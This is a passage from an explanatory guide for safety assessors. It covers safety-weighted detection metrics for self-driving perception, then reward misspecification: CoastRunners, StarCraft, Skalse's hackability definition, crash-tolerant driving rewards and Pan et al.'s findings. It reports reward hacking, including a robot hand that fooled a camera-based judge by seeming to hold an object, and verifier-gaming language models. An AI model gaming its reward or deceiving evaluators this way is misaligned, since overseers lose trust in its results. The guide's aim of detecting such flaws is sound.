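With cut-offs of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s, an object that is 15 m away and will pass within 10 m in 4 s scores 0.75 on each, for a combined weight of 0.98. Each object then contributes its weight to precision and recall, instead of a count of one.

They applied the metric to nine detectors on cars in nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, using 1,500 combinations of cut-offs. The ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations (38%) when a box had to be centred within 0.5 m of the car, and in 1,425 (95%) when 4 m was close enough. These percentages exaggerate the practical effect, because many of the detectors were nearly tied. In one combination, the top detector led the runner-up by 0.722 to 0.717 on AP but trailed it by 0.7895 to 0.7903 on the weighted version. At 0.5 m, the two camera-only detectors came last in every combination.

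Weighting a metric for safety sometimes leaves the ranking of systems unchanged. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented at a conference in 2020, gives four systems safety scores of 0.47, 0.13, 0.19 and 0.58. Their precision scores of 0.50, 0.32, 0.43 and 0.52 rank them in the same order.

A physical quantity is easier to interpret than a weight between 0 and 1. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the hardest braking it would require. For a stationary object at distance R, a vehicle with speed v and reaction time t has to brake at

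a = v² / (2(R − vt))

At 36 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 s, the van would have to brake at 7.1 m/s² to stop before reaching a person 10 m ahead, which is slightly more than its brakes can achieve. If the person is 80 m ahead, the required braking is 0.65 m/s².

Kaul and colleagues score a phantom, a detection of something that isn't there, by multiplying the average braking it would require by how long it lasts. On the nuScenes dataset, this changed the ranking of two of their three perception systems. AB3DMOT produced fewer phantom cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but they would cause more unnecessary loss of speed in total (60,242 m/s against 39,955) because they lasted longer. On another dataset, Argoverse 2, AB3DMOT was better on both measures. The third system, BEVFusion, had by far the fewest phantom cars on nuScenes but missed the most real ones, so a single score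 for all errors would hide the trade-off between phantom and missed cars.

Their method also flags many harmless errors. About 90% of the missed cars it rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, because its collision check doesn't account for lanes. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to find failures worth investigating, but advise against using them for safety certification. *EPSM* (2025) takes lane detection into account when weighting objects, but similarly warns that its method cannot guarantee a vehicle's safety.

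Both sets of rankings concern cars or trucks, so they are weaker evidence for a pedestrian detector. Someone standing at the kerb may step out at any moment, so a weight based on current velocity can be badly wrong. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a metric that focuses on uncertainty about how people will move.

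### Whether the weighted metrics predict better driving

Another approach is to judge detection errors by how much they change driving software's plan. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network to predict where a car would drive, given the objects around it. They ran this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predicted probability distributions, which is zero when they are identical. Missing a car in a nearby car park has little effect on the score because it barely changes the plan.

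To test the planner-based metric, Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. Across 730 responses, the workers agreed with the planner-based metric 79% of the time and with the standard nuScenes score 21% of the time. The researchers had added the errors artificially and selected 75 scenes on which the metrics disagreed, so the result doesn't show how often the metrics would rank real detectors differently. Some workers' comments also suggested that they misunderstood the task.

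Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) measured driving outcomes in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight detector designs, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and tested all 16 resulting models with the same planner on 36 simulated routes. They calculated how strongly each detection metric correlated, ignoring the sign, with an overall driving score and with the number of collisions.

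| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in end point of planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The planner-based measures, which were simpler than the one from Philion and colleagues, did worse than plain AP. Weighting AP by the inverse of distance raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score, partly because the weighted version favours cautious systems that complete less of the route.

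This is good evidence that AP can separate poor detectors from good ones. It is weaker evidence about the choice between A and B, because half of the 16 models were only half trained, which probably widened the range of quality. Correlations tend to be higher across a wide range than among a few models of similar quality. The result for distance weighting is the most relevant for an assessor mainly concerned with collisions, and it supports B.

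Results also depend on the planner. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), one planner succeeded on 89.7% of test events and another on only 56.8%, even though both received the true objects in view. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing planner-based scores only when they come from the same planner. The van uses a simple braking rule as its planner, so the engineers can run each detector's boxes through that rule and count the late and unnecessary brake commands.

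### How medical imaging researchers choose a metric

Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) observe in *Metrics Reloaded* that doctors can judge a treatment by survival or complications, but researchers usually judge image-analysis software by metrics that stand in for clinical need. A companion paper, *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023), identifies 37 sources of error, drawn from repeated surveys of 62 experts and suggestions from other researchers. It groups them into treating the task as the wrong type of problem, choosing an unsuitable metric for the right type, and applying a suitable metric badly.

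Treating detection as outlining belongs to the first group. The Dice coefficient is twice the number of pixels that the prediction and the reference share, divided by the total number of pixels in both. Suppose a scan contains one tumour of 1,000 pixels and two of 20 pixels each. A model that outlines the large tumour perfectly and misses both small ones scores 2,000/2,040, or 0.98. A model that outlines both small tumours perfectly but covers only 800 pixels of the large one scores 1,680/1,880, or 0.89. If the doctor needs to know whether new tumours have appeared, the first model is much worse.

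Accuracy also ignores how serious each error is. It counts one error whether a model grades a severe disease as mild or as nearly severe. For such cases, the 2023 paper recommends expected cost, which weights each type of error by a stated penalty.

A metric's name doesn't always indicate what it measures. Mean average precision is normally the average precision for each type of object, averaged over all types. A well-known 2018 competition on outlining cells used the name for a different metric, in which "precision" was correct detections divided by the sum of correct detections, false alarms and misses. With 8 correct detections, 2 false alarms and 2 misses, ordinary precision is 0.80 and the competition's version is 0.67. Later papers copied the competition's definition. Metrics are also often chosen because they are common practice, as they were in 24% of 138 biomedical competitions between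 2018 and 2022.

*Metrics Reloaded* proposes a three-step procedure for choosing metrics, instead of choosing them by habit. Researchers first write a "problem fingerprint", which records what the user cares about and the relevant properties of the objects, dataset and model output. They then use the fingerprint to follow a decision tree to a set of suitable metrics. Finally, they follow guidance on applying those metrics, for example when some patients have many more images than others.

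For the van, the fingerprint would record that the task is to detect separate people, that missing a nearby person is far worse than missing a distant one, that distant people occupy few pixels, and that consecutive frames often show the same person. The last entry would keep the engineers from counting 200 frames of one pedestrian as 200 successes. The procedure is based on expert agreement, which is strong evidence about what can go wrong with a metric but weaker evidence that following the steps makes systems safer.

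### Labels that stand in for the wanted quantity

Every metric so far depends on the labels being right, but a label can accurately record the wrong thing. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives an example from cell biology. The task is to predict where the protein fibrillarin lies within part of the nucleolus, a structure inside the cell nucleus, which calls for outlining the protein's location. If researchers instead treat the task as reconstructing an image, they use pixel brightness as the reference answer. Predictions can then correlate closely with brightness but match the outlines poorly.

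The van's labels have a related weakness. A labeller who sees a single frame can record whether someone is in the van's path now, but the braking software needs a prediction for the next two seconds. The engineers could make the labels fit that need better by looking ahead in the recording and labelling anyone who enters the path within that time. The new labels would still be a proxy, because a person who stayed on the kerb only because the van was coming would get the label "no pedestrian in the path".

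Labelling mistakes can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a night-time test set shows 200 pedestrians, and the labellers miss 20 who are wearing dark clothes. Detector C finds only the 180 labelled people, so its measured precision and recall are both 100%. Detector D finds all 200, but the extra 20 count as false alarms, so its measured precision is 90%. More test data from the same labellers would make the engineers more confident in wrongly choosing C.

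### Checks an assessor can run

A table of error weights shows how much each type of error matters relative to the others. Under the earlier assumptions for the vans, one miss in ten and one ghost-braking event in 1,000 end in a serious crash. Suppose also that misses at close range cannot be corrected and that later frames correct 99% of misses at long range.

| Error | Serious crashes per error | Relative cost |
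|---|---|---|
| Near pedestrian missed | 0.1 | 100 |
| Far pedestrian missed | 0.001 | 1 |
| Ghost braking | 0.001 | 1 |

The table also implies a braking threshold. If the detector's score were an accurate probability p that someone is in the path and close, braking would have the lower expected loss whenever 100p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above about 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 would be right only if a miss and a false alarm were equally bad.

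Where engineers lack figures like these, the risk classes in ISO 26262 can help order the rows. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* lists severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, with survival uncertain), and controllability from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). These are ordered categories, so S3 does not mean three times as bad as S1. The standard also has classes for exposure, but multiplying by exposure would count it twice if each situation already appears in the test set as often as it does on the road.

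The assessor can then re-rank the candidates using the costs. A's misses cost 10 × 100 + 20 = 1,020, and B's cost 100 + 59 = 159. B remains the better choice unless it adds more than 861 ghost-braking events over the same recordings. The assessor should compare detectors at the thresholds they would use on the road. Kaul and colleagues used a score threshold of 0.1 for all three systems and list this as a limitation, because the same score means different things for different detectors.

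Finally, someone with relevant expertise should label a sample again without seeing the original labels or the detector's output. A random sample of 300 pedestrians from the test set for A and B would include only about 30 near ones, so the reviewer should over-sample those. The sample should include cases where the detector and the label agree, because reviewing only disagreements would miss every mistake that the detector has learned to copy. Label errors also limit what the test can show. If labellers overlook 2% of near pedestrians, the test set can't establish that a detector misses only 0.1%.

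### Whether hazard weights are any better

One objection to hazard weights is that they are proxies too. Ceccarelli and Montecchi had 1,500 combinations of cut-offs to choose from, and they say the right one depends on the application. The formula can also vary. A later paper on the same model, *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), describes the combined weight as a linear combination of the three scores. An object that scores 0.75 for distance and zero for the other two has a weight of 0.75 under the 2022 formula and 0.25 under an equal-weighted average. An engineer who favored a particular detector could probably find a defensible formula that ranked it first.

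The objection is correct, but it applies equally to ordinary recall, which sets w to 1, a value nobody would choose after thinking about the van. The weights also don't need to be accurate if every plausible value leads to the same decision. B beats A for any w above 4.3, so an assessor who thinks w should be 20 and a colleague who thinks it should be 500 can agree on B. If the ranking changes within the plausible range, the person accountable for injuries should choose the weights before learning which detector they would put first.

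A separate limit on how many nearby objects the system misses adds protection because no number of distant detections can make up for exceeding it. The limit still depends on how someone defines "nearby", but that definition is much easier to inspect than a formula with three cut-offs.

Engineers should be more careful with the weights when they also use them for training. Ceccarelli and Montecchi planned to train a detector to maximise their weighted metric, and expected it to be far less effective on objects that are irrelevant to driving. If the weights wrongly treat a child on the pavement as irrelevant, such training could produce a detector that overlooks the child, and the weighted metric would barely fall. This is close to reward hacking, in which a system scores well through behaviour that defeats the intended goal. The engineers should keep at least one measure out of both training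 and model selection, such as the number of late brake commands on recordings that experts have labelled independently.

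## Checking a reward function against the goal

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used the game's score as the reward and assumed that a high score would reflect finishing the race, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the boat circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players.

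Simple arithmetic before training could have revealed this. Suppose the course has 30 targets and takes two minutes to complete, and a circuit of the lagoon takes 10 seconds and hits three targets. In two minutes, a boat that circles the lagoon hits 36 targets, six more than a boat that completes the course.

A reward function encodes a goal through the total reward it gives each behaviour. Training favours policies with a higher expected total, so the function in effect ranks everything the agent could do. An assessor can describe two behaviours on paper, add up the reward for each, and check whether the people responsible would rank them the same way. This doesn't require a trained agent, but it only covers behaviours that somebody thinks of.

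### Flawed scores and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by learned systems, 16 of them new accounts from the scientists involved. They divide the reward-hacking cases into those where the score was wrong and those where the environment let the agent avoid the task.

Both kinds of flaw occurred in one benchmark, where teams of agents fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. One version of the reward gave points for damaging enemy units. Some enemies have shields that regenerate, so the agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again. This was a flaw in the score. In other experiments, agents ran out of the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in software then took over and fought well, so the reward went up even though the agents had learned nothing about fighting. Here the flaw was in the environment,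 and the researchers fixed it by changing what happened at the boundary. They could instead have penalised the agents for leaving, which would have made it look like a flaw in the score. Dharna and colleagues accept that the distinction is fuzzy.

Distinguishing flaws in the reward function from flaws in the simulator helps an assessor know where to look for each. An assessor who reads the reward function may find that a warehouse robot can earn a second point by lifting a box off a packing station and putting it back, but will not learn from it that simulated people always step aside when the robot comes within 1 m. In that simulator, a robot that drives straight at people never touches anyone, so even a well-chosen penalty for contact has no effect.

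Most of the cases come from games and simulators, but physical systems have the same problem. In 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. The search found a circuit that picked up radio waves from nearby computers, and the waves were stable enough over the 2-millisecond measurement for the circuit to score well. Dharna and colleagues chose cases for being surprising, so the collection is good evidence that reward hacking takes many forms but no evidence of how often it happens.

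### When a reward is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let S(π) be the expected total of the specified reward under policy π, and H(π) the expected total of the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

S(π) < S(π′) and H(π) > H(π′)

The test is whether a change of policy could raise the specified reward while lowering the true one. This is stricter than the acceptable-set test, which covers only the top-scoring policies.

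Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. A reward of 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two outcomes, though it can tie outcomes that the owner would rank differently. A reward for the attic alone is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

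That example allows only eight policies. If the agent can also choose at random, unhackable pairs are much more limited. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, the two rewards in an unhackable pair must rank the policies in the same order, or one of them must give every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training.

The warehouse robot shows why. Suppose it has three fixed policies, and each morning it could also toss a coin between two of them.

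| Policy | True value H | Reward S |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |
| Drive slowly | 9 | 4 |
| Drive quickly | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin between parked and quick | 5 | 5 |

The two columns rank the fixed policies in the same order, but driving slowly has a higher true value than the coin toss (9 against 5) and a lower reward (4 against 5). To rule out every such reversal, the reward for driving slowly would have to be exactly nine-tenths of the way from the reward for staying parked to the reward for driving quickly. The true values have this same spacing, so the reward would then be a rescaling of the true value.

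The general reason is that a policy's expected total reward is linear. It is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy takes it there. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between two policies therefore gives the average of their expected totals. Skalse and colleagues use a longer argument for policies that randomise afresh at every step, since these don't carry the result of a single toss through to later steps. When the available policies can vary freely in all directions, and two linear functions point in different directions, some small change in behaviour must raise one function and lower the other. Limiting the set to policies that score almost as well as the best does not prevent this, because small changes in every direction remain possible.

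Nearly every reward function is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition. They call the definition arguably too strict and stress that a hackable reward may never lead to hacking. When Pan and colleagues built imperfect rewards for nine settings, hacking occurred in five. It is more useful for an assessor to ask which behaviours the reward ranks in the wrong order, how much harm the wrong ranking could cause, and how likely the system is to learn to exploit it during training.

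### What a small error guarantees

An alternative is to accept some disagreement and limit its size. By the bound given earlier, if S and H never differ by more than ε for any feasible policy, the policy that maximises S loses at most 2ε of true value. The same argument works when training stops short of the maximum, at a policy t whose score is within η of the highest possible. With h again the best policy by H,

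H(h) ≤ S(h) + ε ≤ S(t) + η + ε ≤ H(t) + 2ε + η

so the loss is at most 2ε + η. Even with perfect optimisation, no bound smaller than 2ε is possible. If ε is 10, a policy worth 100 and a policy worth 80 can both score 90, and training may pick either.

The proof is sound, but engineers can rarely establish ε, because it must cover every feasible policy, including those they haven't tested. Suppose they compare reward and true value for 20 policies and never find a gap of more than 5 points per shift. If ε were 5, the loss would be at most 10 points. Training then finds a policy that lifts the same box on and off a station 900 times a shift, which earns 900 points and is worth nothing, so ε is actually at least 900. Because training searches for high reward, it can find policies whose reward is high only because the error is large.

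Small errors also add up over time. If the reward is wrong by at most 0.001 points per second, it can be wrong by up to 18 points over a five-hour shift, and the bound on the loss is 36 points.

### Correlation with a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject a fixed limit on the error for a similar reason: in many realistic cases, the specified and true rewards differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. They start from how designers usually choose a reward, by imagining typical behaviour and picking something that tracks the goal when the system behaves that way. They call a specified reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

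*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes a similar comparison with the stricter definition, applying it to a set of just two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises a corrected reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues describe a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. Under the reference policy, in which the automated cars drive like people, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But when trained to maximise average speed, the automated cars block the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward fell from −2,280 under the reference policy to −57,380. It also fell below the reference level in the other four environments they tested,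 including an insulin-dosing simulator.

They also prove how much a correlation can guarantee. Let r be the correlation and g the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Then the gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

(g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.8, and the reference policy spends 1% of its time close to people. If a new policy spends 10% of its time there and otherwise has the same mix, χ² is about 0.8, and any proxy gain above 0.54 standard deviations guarantees a true gain. If the new policy spends half its time there, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain has to exceed 3 standard deviations for the same guarantee. If the new policy does something that the reference policy never does, no proxy gain guarantees a true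 gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues use this result to design a penalty that keeps training close to the reference policy. With the best version of the penalty, the true reward in the traffic simulator was −1,150, about twice as good as the reference policy's. An assessor can use the result more simply, to judge how far to trust a correlation in old records. Suppose the engineers compare their reward with supervisors' ratings of human-driven forklifts, using records in which nobody was hit. A reward that ignores contact with people would correlate with the ratings exactly as well as an otherwise identical one that penalises it.

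### Crash rates implied by published driving rewards

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked real reward functions by inspection. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. They propose eight checks. Failing any of the first four in the table indicates a flaw, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

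| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Does the reward give hints about how to drive, as well as measuring outcomes? | Yes in 13 of 19 papers |
| Does it rank two trips differently from how people would? | Yes in 7 of 9 rewards |
| Does it tolerate more risk than people would? | Yes in all 9 rewards |
| Does it encourage a loophole that agents learn? | No blatant cases, one subtle one |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count |
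| Does it count the same outcome twice? | No count |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes for all 8 teams that described their process |
| Does the paper leave out part of the problem's definition? | Yes in 9 of 10 papers |

Giving an agent hints is called reward shaping, and designers use it because the agent may otherwise go a long time without any reward. The reward function in one paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. Shaping can also create loops like the one in the lagoon. If the warehouse robot earns 0.1 points for every metre it moves towards a station and loses nothing for moving away, driving back and forth over 10 m earns one point per round trip, the same as a delivery.

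The loop disappears if the robot loses 0.1 points for every metre it moves away. More generally, engineers can give each position a value Φ and set the hint for each move to Φ(new position) − Φ(old position). If rewards are undiscounted, the hints over a shift add up to Φ(last position) − Φ(first position). When every shift starts and ends in the same dock, this sum is zero for every policy, so the hints can't change how the policies rank. Knox and colleagues recommend methods with guarantees of this kind, but none of the eight shaped rewards they studied in detail had such a guarantee.

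"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" checks how reward functions rank trips by comparing a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions that could be evaluated gave the crashing car a higher total than the parked one. According to the paper, a reward function from 2017 added 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage.

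For the other two rewards, they calculated how often a car could crash before its average total fell to that of a parked car. Let G be the total reward for a trip, and let p be the share of trips that succeed. The totals are equal when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

If the totals are −5 for parking, 10 for success and −10 for a crash, p is 0.25, or one successful trip for every three crashes. If a successful trip is 1 km and a crash happens 0.5 km into a trip, the car drives an average of 0.83 km per crash.

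One of the two, from a 2018 paper by Isele and colleagues, rewarded a car for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. Suppose a crossing takes 10 seconds, a crash happens halfway through, and a parked car runs out of time after 20 seconds. The totals are 0.5, −10.25 and −1, so p is 0.86. A car that crashed in one of every eight crossings would still score higher on average than one that stayed parked.

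Knox and colleagues estimated how often a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 crashes. Under all nine reward functions, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still earn more reward on average by driving than by staying parked.

These figures depend on assumptions, including trips of 1 km where a paper gave no length, but the factor of 2,000 is so large that even sizeable errors would not change the conclusion. A fairer objection is that the figures may not reflect practice, since the rewards date from 2017 to 2020, researchers used them in experiments and not in cars on public roads, and one was for a racing game. The figures still show that experienced researchers can publish a reward without noticing that it ranks a crash above staying parked.

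### The same check on the warehouse robot

Suppose the robot works a five-hour shift at a site with a single aisle, so it can't go around people. Its reward is +1 for each delivery and −50 for each contact with a person.

| Policy | Deliveries | Contacts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 260 | 1 | 210 |
| Careful | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fast policy scores higher, so 60 extra deliveries outweigh a worker's safety under this reward. The two policies would tie if the penalty were 60. Driving scores higher than parking as long as the robot makes more than 50 deliveries per contact. A robot following the fast policy could hit five people in a shift and still score 10 points more than one that never left its dock.

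Converting the penalty into money can help. Knox and colleagues suggest designing driving rewards in a currency, partly because governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life. If a delivery earns one point and is worth $2 to the warehouse, a penalty of 50 points prices a contact with a worker at $100. Most contacts would be far less serious than a death, but a manager should not approve that price in a reward if they would reject it in a safety policy.

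The assessor also needs the rest of the problem's definition, which nine of the ten papers left incomplete. Training usually discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for every time step of delay. At ten steps per second, a delivery 10 seconds from now adds 0.37 points, while a contact a minute from now subtracts only 0.12. Discounting can therefore make a dangerous shortcut attractive even when its total reward without discounting is negative.

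The rule for ending a run matters too. Suppose the engineers add a penalty of 0.1 points per second to discourage delay, and end the simulation after any contact. A robot would then lose 60 points by waiting 10 minutes behind a group of people, but only 50 by driving into them.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

All eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they designed their rewards used roughly the same method. They chose quantities to reward, trained an agent, watched what it did, and adjusted the quantities or their weights until the behaviour looked satisfactory. Eight teams is a small sample, but Knox and colleagues suspect from informal conversations that the practice is widespread in other fields.

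Trial and error removes obvious faults, which is probably why the driving papers contained no blatant loopholes. It also fits the reward to one learning algorithm, one simulator and one length of training. Designers often train for longer after settling on a reward, and this can change the result. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the specified and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed, so a designer who stopped checking before the collapse would have approved the reward.

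Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of tuning rewards by trial and error, so their concern about it is reasonable but untested. They accept the practice for hints that designers keep separate from the true reward, and for cases where watching an agent changes the designer's mind about what the task requires. For instance, if the robot blocks a fire door, the engineers may realise that they had never counted blocked exits as harm. By contrast, raising the weight on deliveries because the robot seems slow changes how many deliveries one contact is worth, and the engineers may not notice.

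### Whether a larger penalty solves the problem

Raising the penalty for contact to 61 points would make the careful policy score higher than the fast one. But a slightly faster policy, with 262 deliveries and one contact, would still outscore the careful policy. So would a policy that makes 260 deliveries per shift and hits someone only once in ten shifts, since its average penalty is 6.1 points per shift.

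With a penalty of c points per contact, the reward for 60 extra deliveries exceeds the penalty whenever the robot makes fewer than 60/c contacts per shift. A penalty of 600 sets the break-even rate at one contact in ten shifts, and a penalty of 600,000 sets it at one in 10,000. A larger penalty lowers the break-even rate without eliminating the trade-off, but the engineers can calculate the new rate. If the warehouse can tolerate one contact in 10,000 shifts, a penalty of 50 is too small by a factor of 12,000.

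A very large penalty makes learning harder. Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that an agent that still drives badly will learn that it is safest not to move. They reply that designers can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, or start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They had not tested either idea on the rewards they reviewed.

Rare events can also lead training to choose the wrong policy even when the reward function ranks the policies correctly. Suppose a fast policy hits someone once in 1,000 shifts. With a penalty of 600,000 points, it loses an average of 600 points per shift, which makes it far worse than the careful policy. But a training run of 100 simulated shifts has about a 90% chance of containing no contacts, and in such a run the fast policy looks better.

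A larger penalty also increases the benefit of avoiding detection. Dharna and colleagues describe a robot hand that learned from people's judgements of whether it was holding an object. It learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. If the warehouse robot's bumper misses light contact from the side, a larger penalty gives the robot more incentive to hit people from the side rather than head-on.

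Instead of penalizing contact in the reward, engineers can set a separate limit on it, although Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this shifts the difficulty to specifying the limits. If engineers keep a penalty, they should derive it from the tolerable contact rate and record next to it how many deliveries would offset one contact. The person accountable for injuries in the warehouse should approve that number before training starts.

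## Detecting a misspecified reward from a trained agent's behaviour

An assessor reading a reward function will find only the flaws that someone thinks to look for. After training, the assessor can also examine the agent's behaviour. The basic sign of a misspecified reward is that the specified reward keeps rising during training while an independent measure of the goal stalls or falls.

### Building an independent measure

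Suppose the warehouse robot earns a point whenever the scale at a packing station registers a box. As an independent measure, the engineers count the orders that a packer could ship at the end of a simulated shift. They save a copy of the policy after every million training steps and test each copy.

| Training steps | Reward per shift | Orders ready to ship |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 95 | 90 |
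| 2 million | 160 | 150 |
| 3 million | 205 | 188 |
| 4 million | 430 | 40 |

Between 3 and 4 million steps, the robot learned to lift boxes off the scale and put them back. This looks like a large improvement if you read only the reward column.

The independent measure should not share the reward's weaknesses. A count of orders based on the same scale would have risen too. People judging the robot hand through a single camera mistakenly thought it was holding an object, and a second camera at another angle would probably have shown that it wasn't.

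As with the pedestrian detector, the engineers also have to keep the measure out of training and model selection. If they test 40 saved policies and keep the one with the most orders ready to ship, they favour policies whose count is higher than the true number. They need another measure for the final check, such as a packer's inspection of the boxes, and they should use it only once.

Reward hacking can occur even while an independent measure of performance is rising. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies language models that earn a reward whenever an automatic checker accepts their answer. Suppose the checker never rejects a correct answer. At first it accepts 60% of answers, and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all answers are correct. If training raises the acceptance rate to 80% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong to 20%, then 64% of all answers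 are correct, but wrong answers that earn the reward have risen from 6% to 16% of the total. The assessor should therefore count harmful shortcuts separately from average success.

### How more capable agents exploit a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, posed the problem that later detectors try to solve. They trained agents on nine imperfect rewards in four simulators, then scored the agents with a true reward not used in training. The simulators covered motorway traffic with a few automated cars, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid.

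They sorted the flaws into three types. A misweighted reward includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong importance. A reward with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A reward with an error of scope measures the right quantity, but only in some places or at some times.

| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | Type | Did true reward fall? | Was there an abrupt change? |
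|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
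| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Ontological | Yes | No |

In the main experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters in the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks tended to earn more of the specified reward and less of the true one. In four cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size.

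The motorway merge is the clearest example. Rewarding average speed led to the same blocked on-ramps that Laidlaw and colleagues later reported, but only the larger networks learned to stop the automated car on the ramp. Small networks let it join the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. To an engineer who tested only small networks, the reward would have appeared to work, with no gradual decline to warn of the later failure.

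Other gains in ability had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues gave the traffic agent finer control over acceleration, the specified reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, slightly lowered the true reward. Longer training on Riverraid first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though their summary lists the specified reward for that game as harmless. An assessor should therefore repeat the tests whenever engineers enlarge the network, train it for longer, or improve the robot's sensors or controls.

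The insulin result depends on whose goal counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues assumed a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much more insulin that the total cost went up. Many patients and most doctors would consider the lower risk an improvement despite the higher cost.

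A "no" in the table also does not mean that nobody saw reward hacking. In Riverraid, some agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, where it could survive without shooting.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted policy

In many applications, nobody can measure the true reward often enough to watch for a sudden drop. Pan and colleagues therefore tested detectors that compare a new policy with a trusted one, a smaller network whose behaviour people have checked and found acceptable. At regular intervals, the detector takes the situation that the new policy has reached and calculates how differently the two policies would act there. One measure is a form of the Hellinger distance:

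½ × Σ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities that the new and trusted policies assign to action a. The distance is 0 if these probabilities are the same for every action and 1 if the policies never choose the same action.

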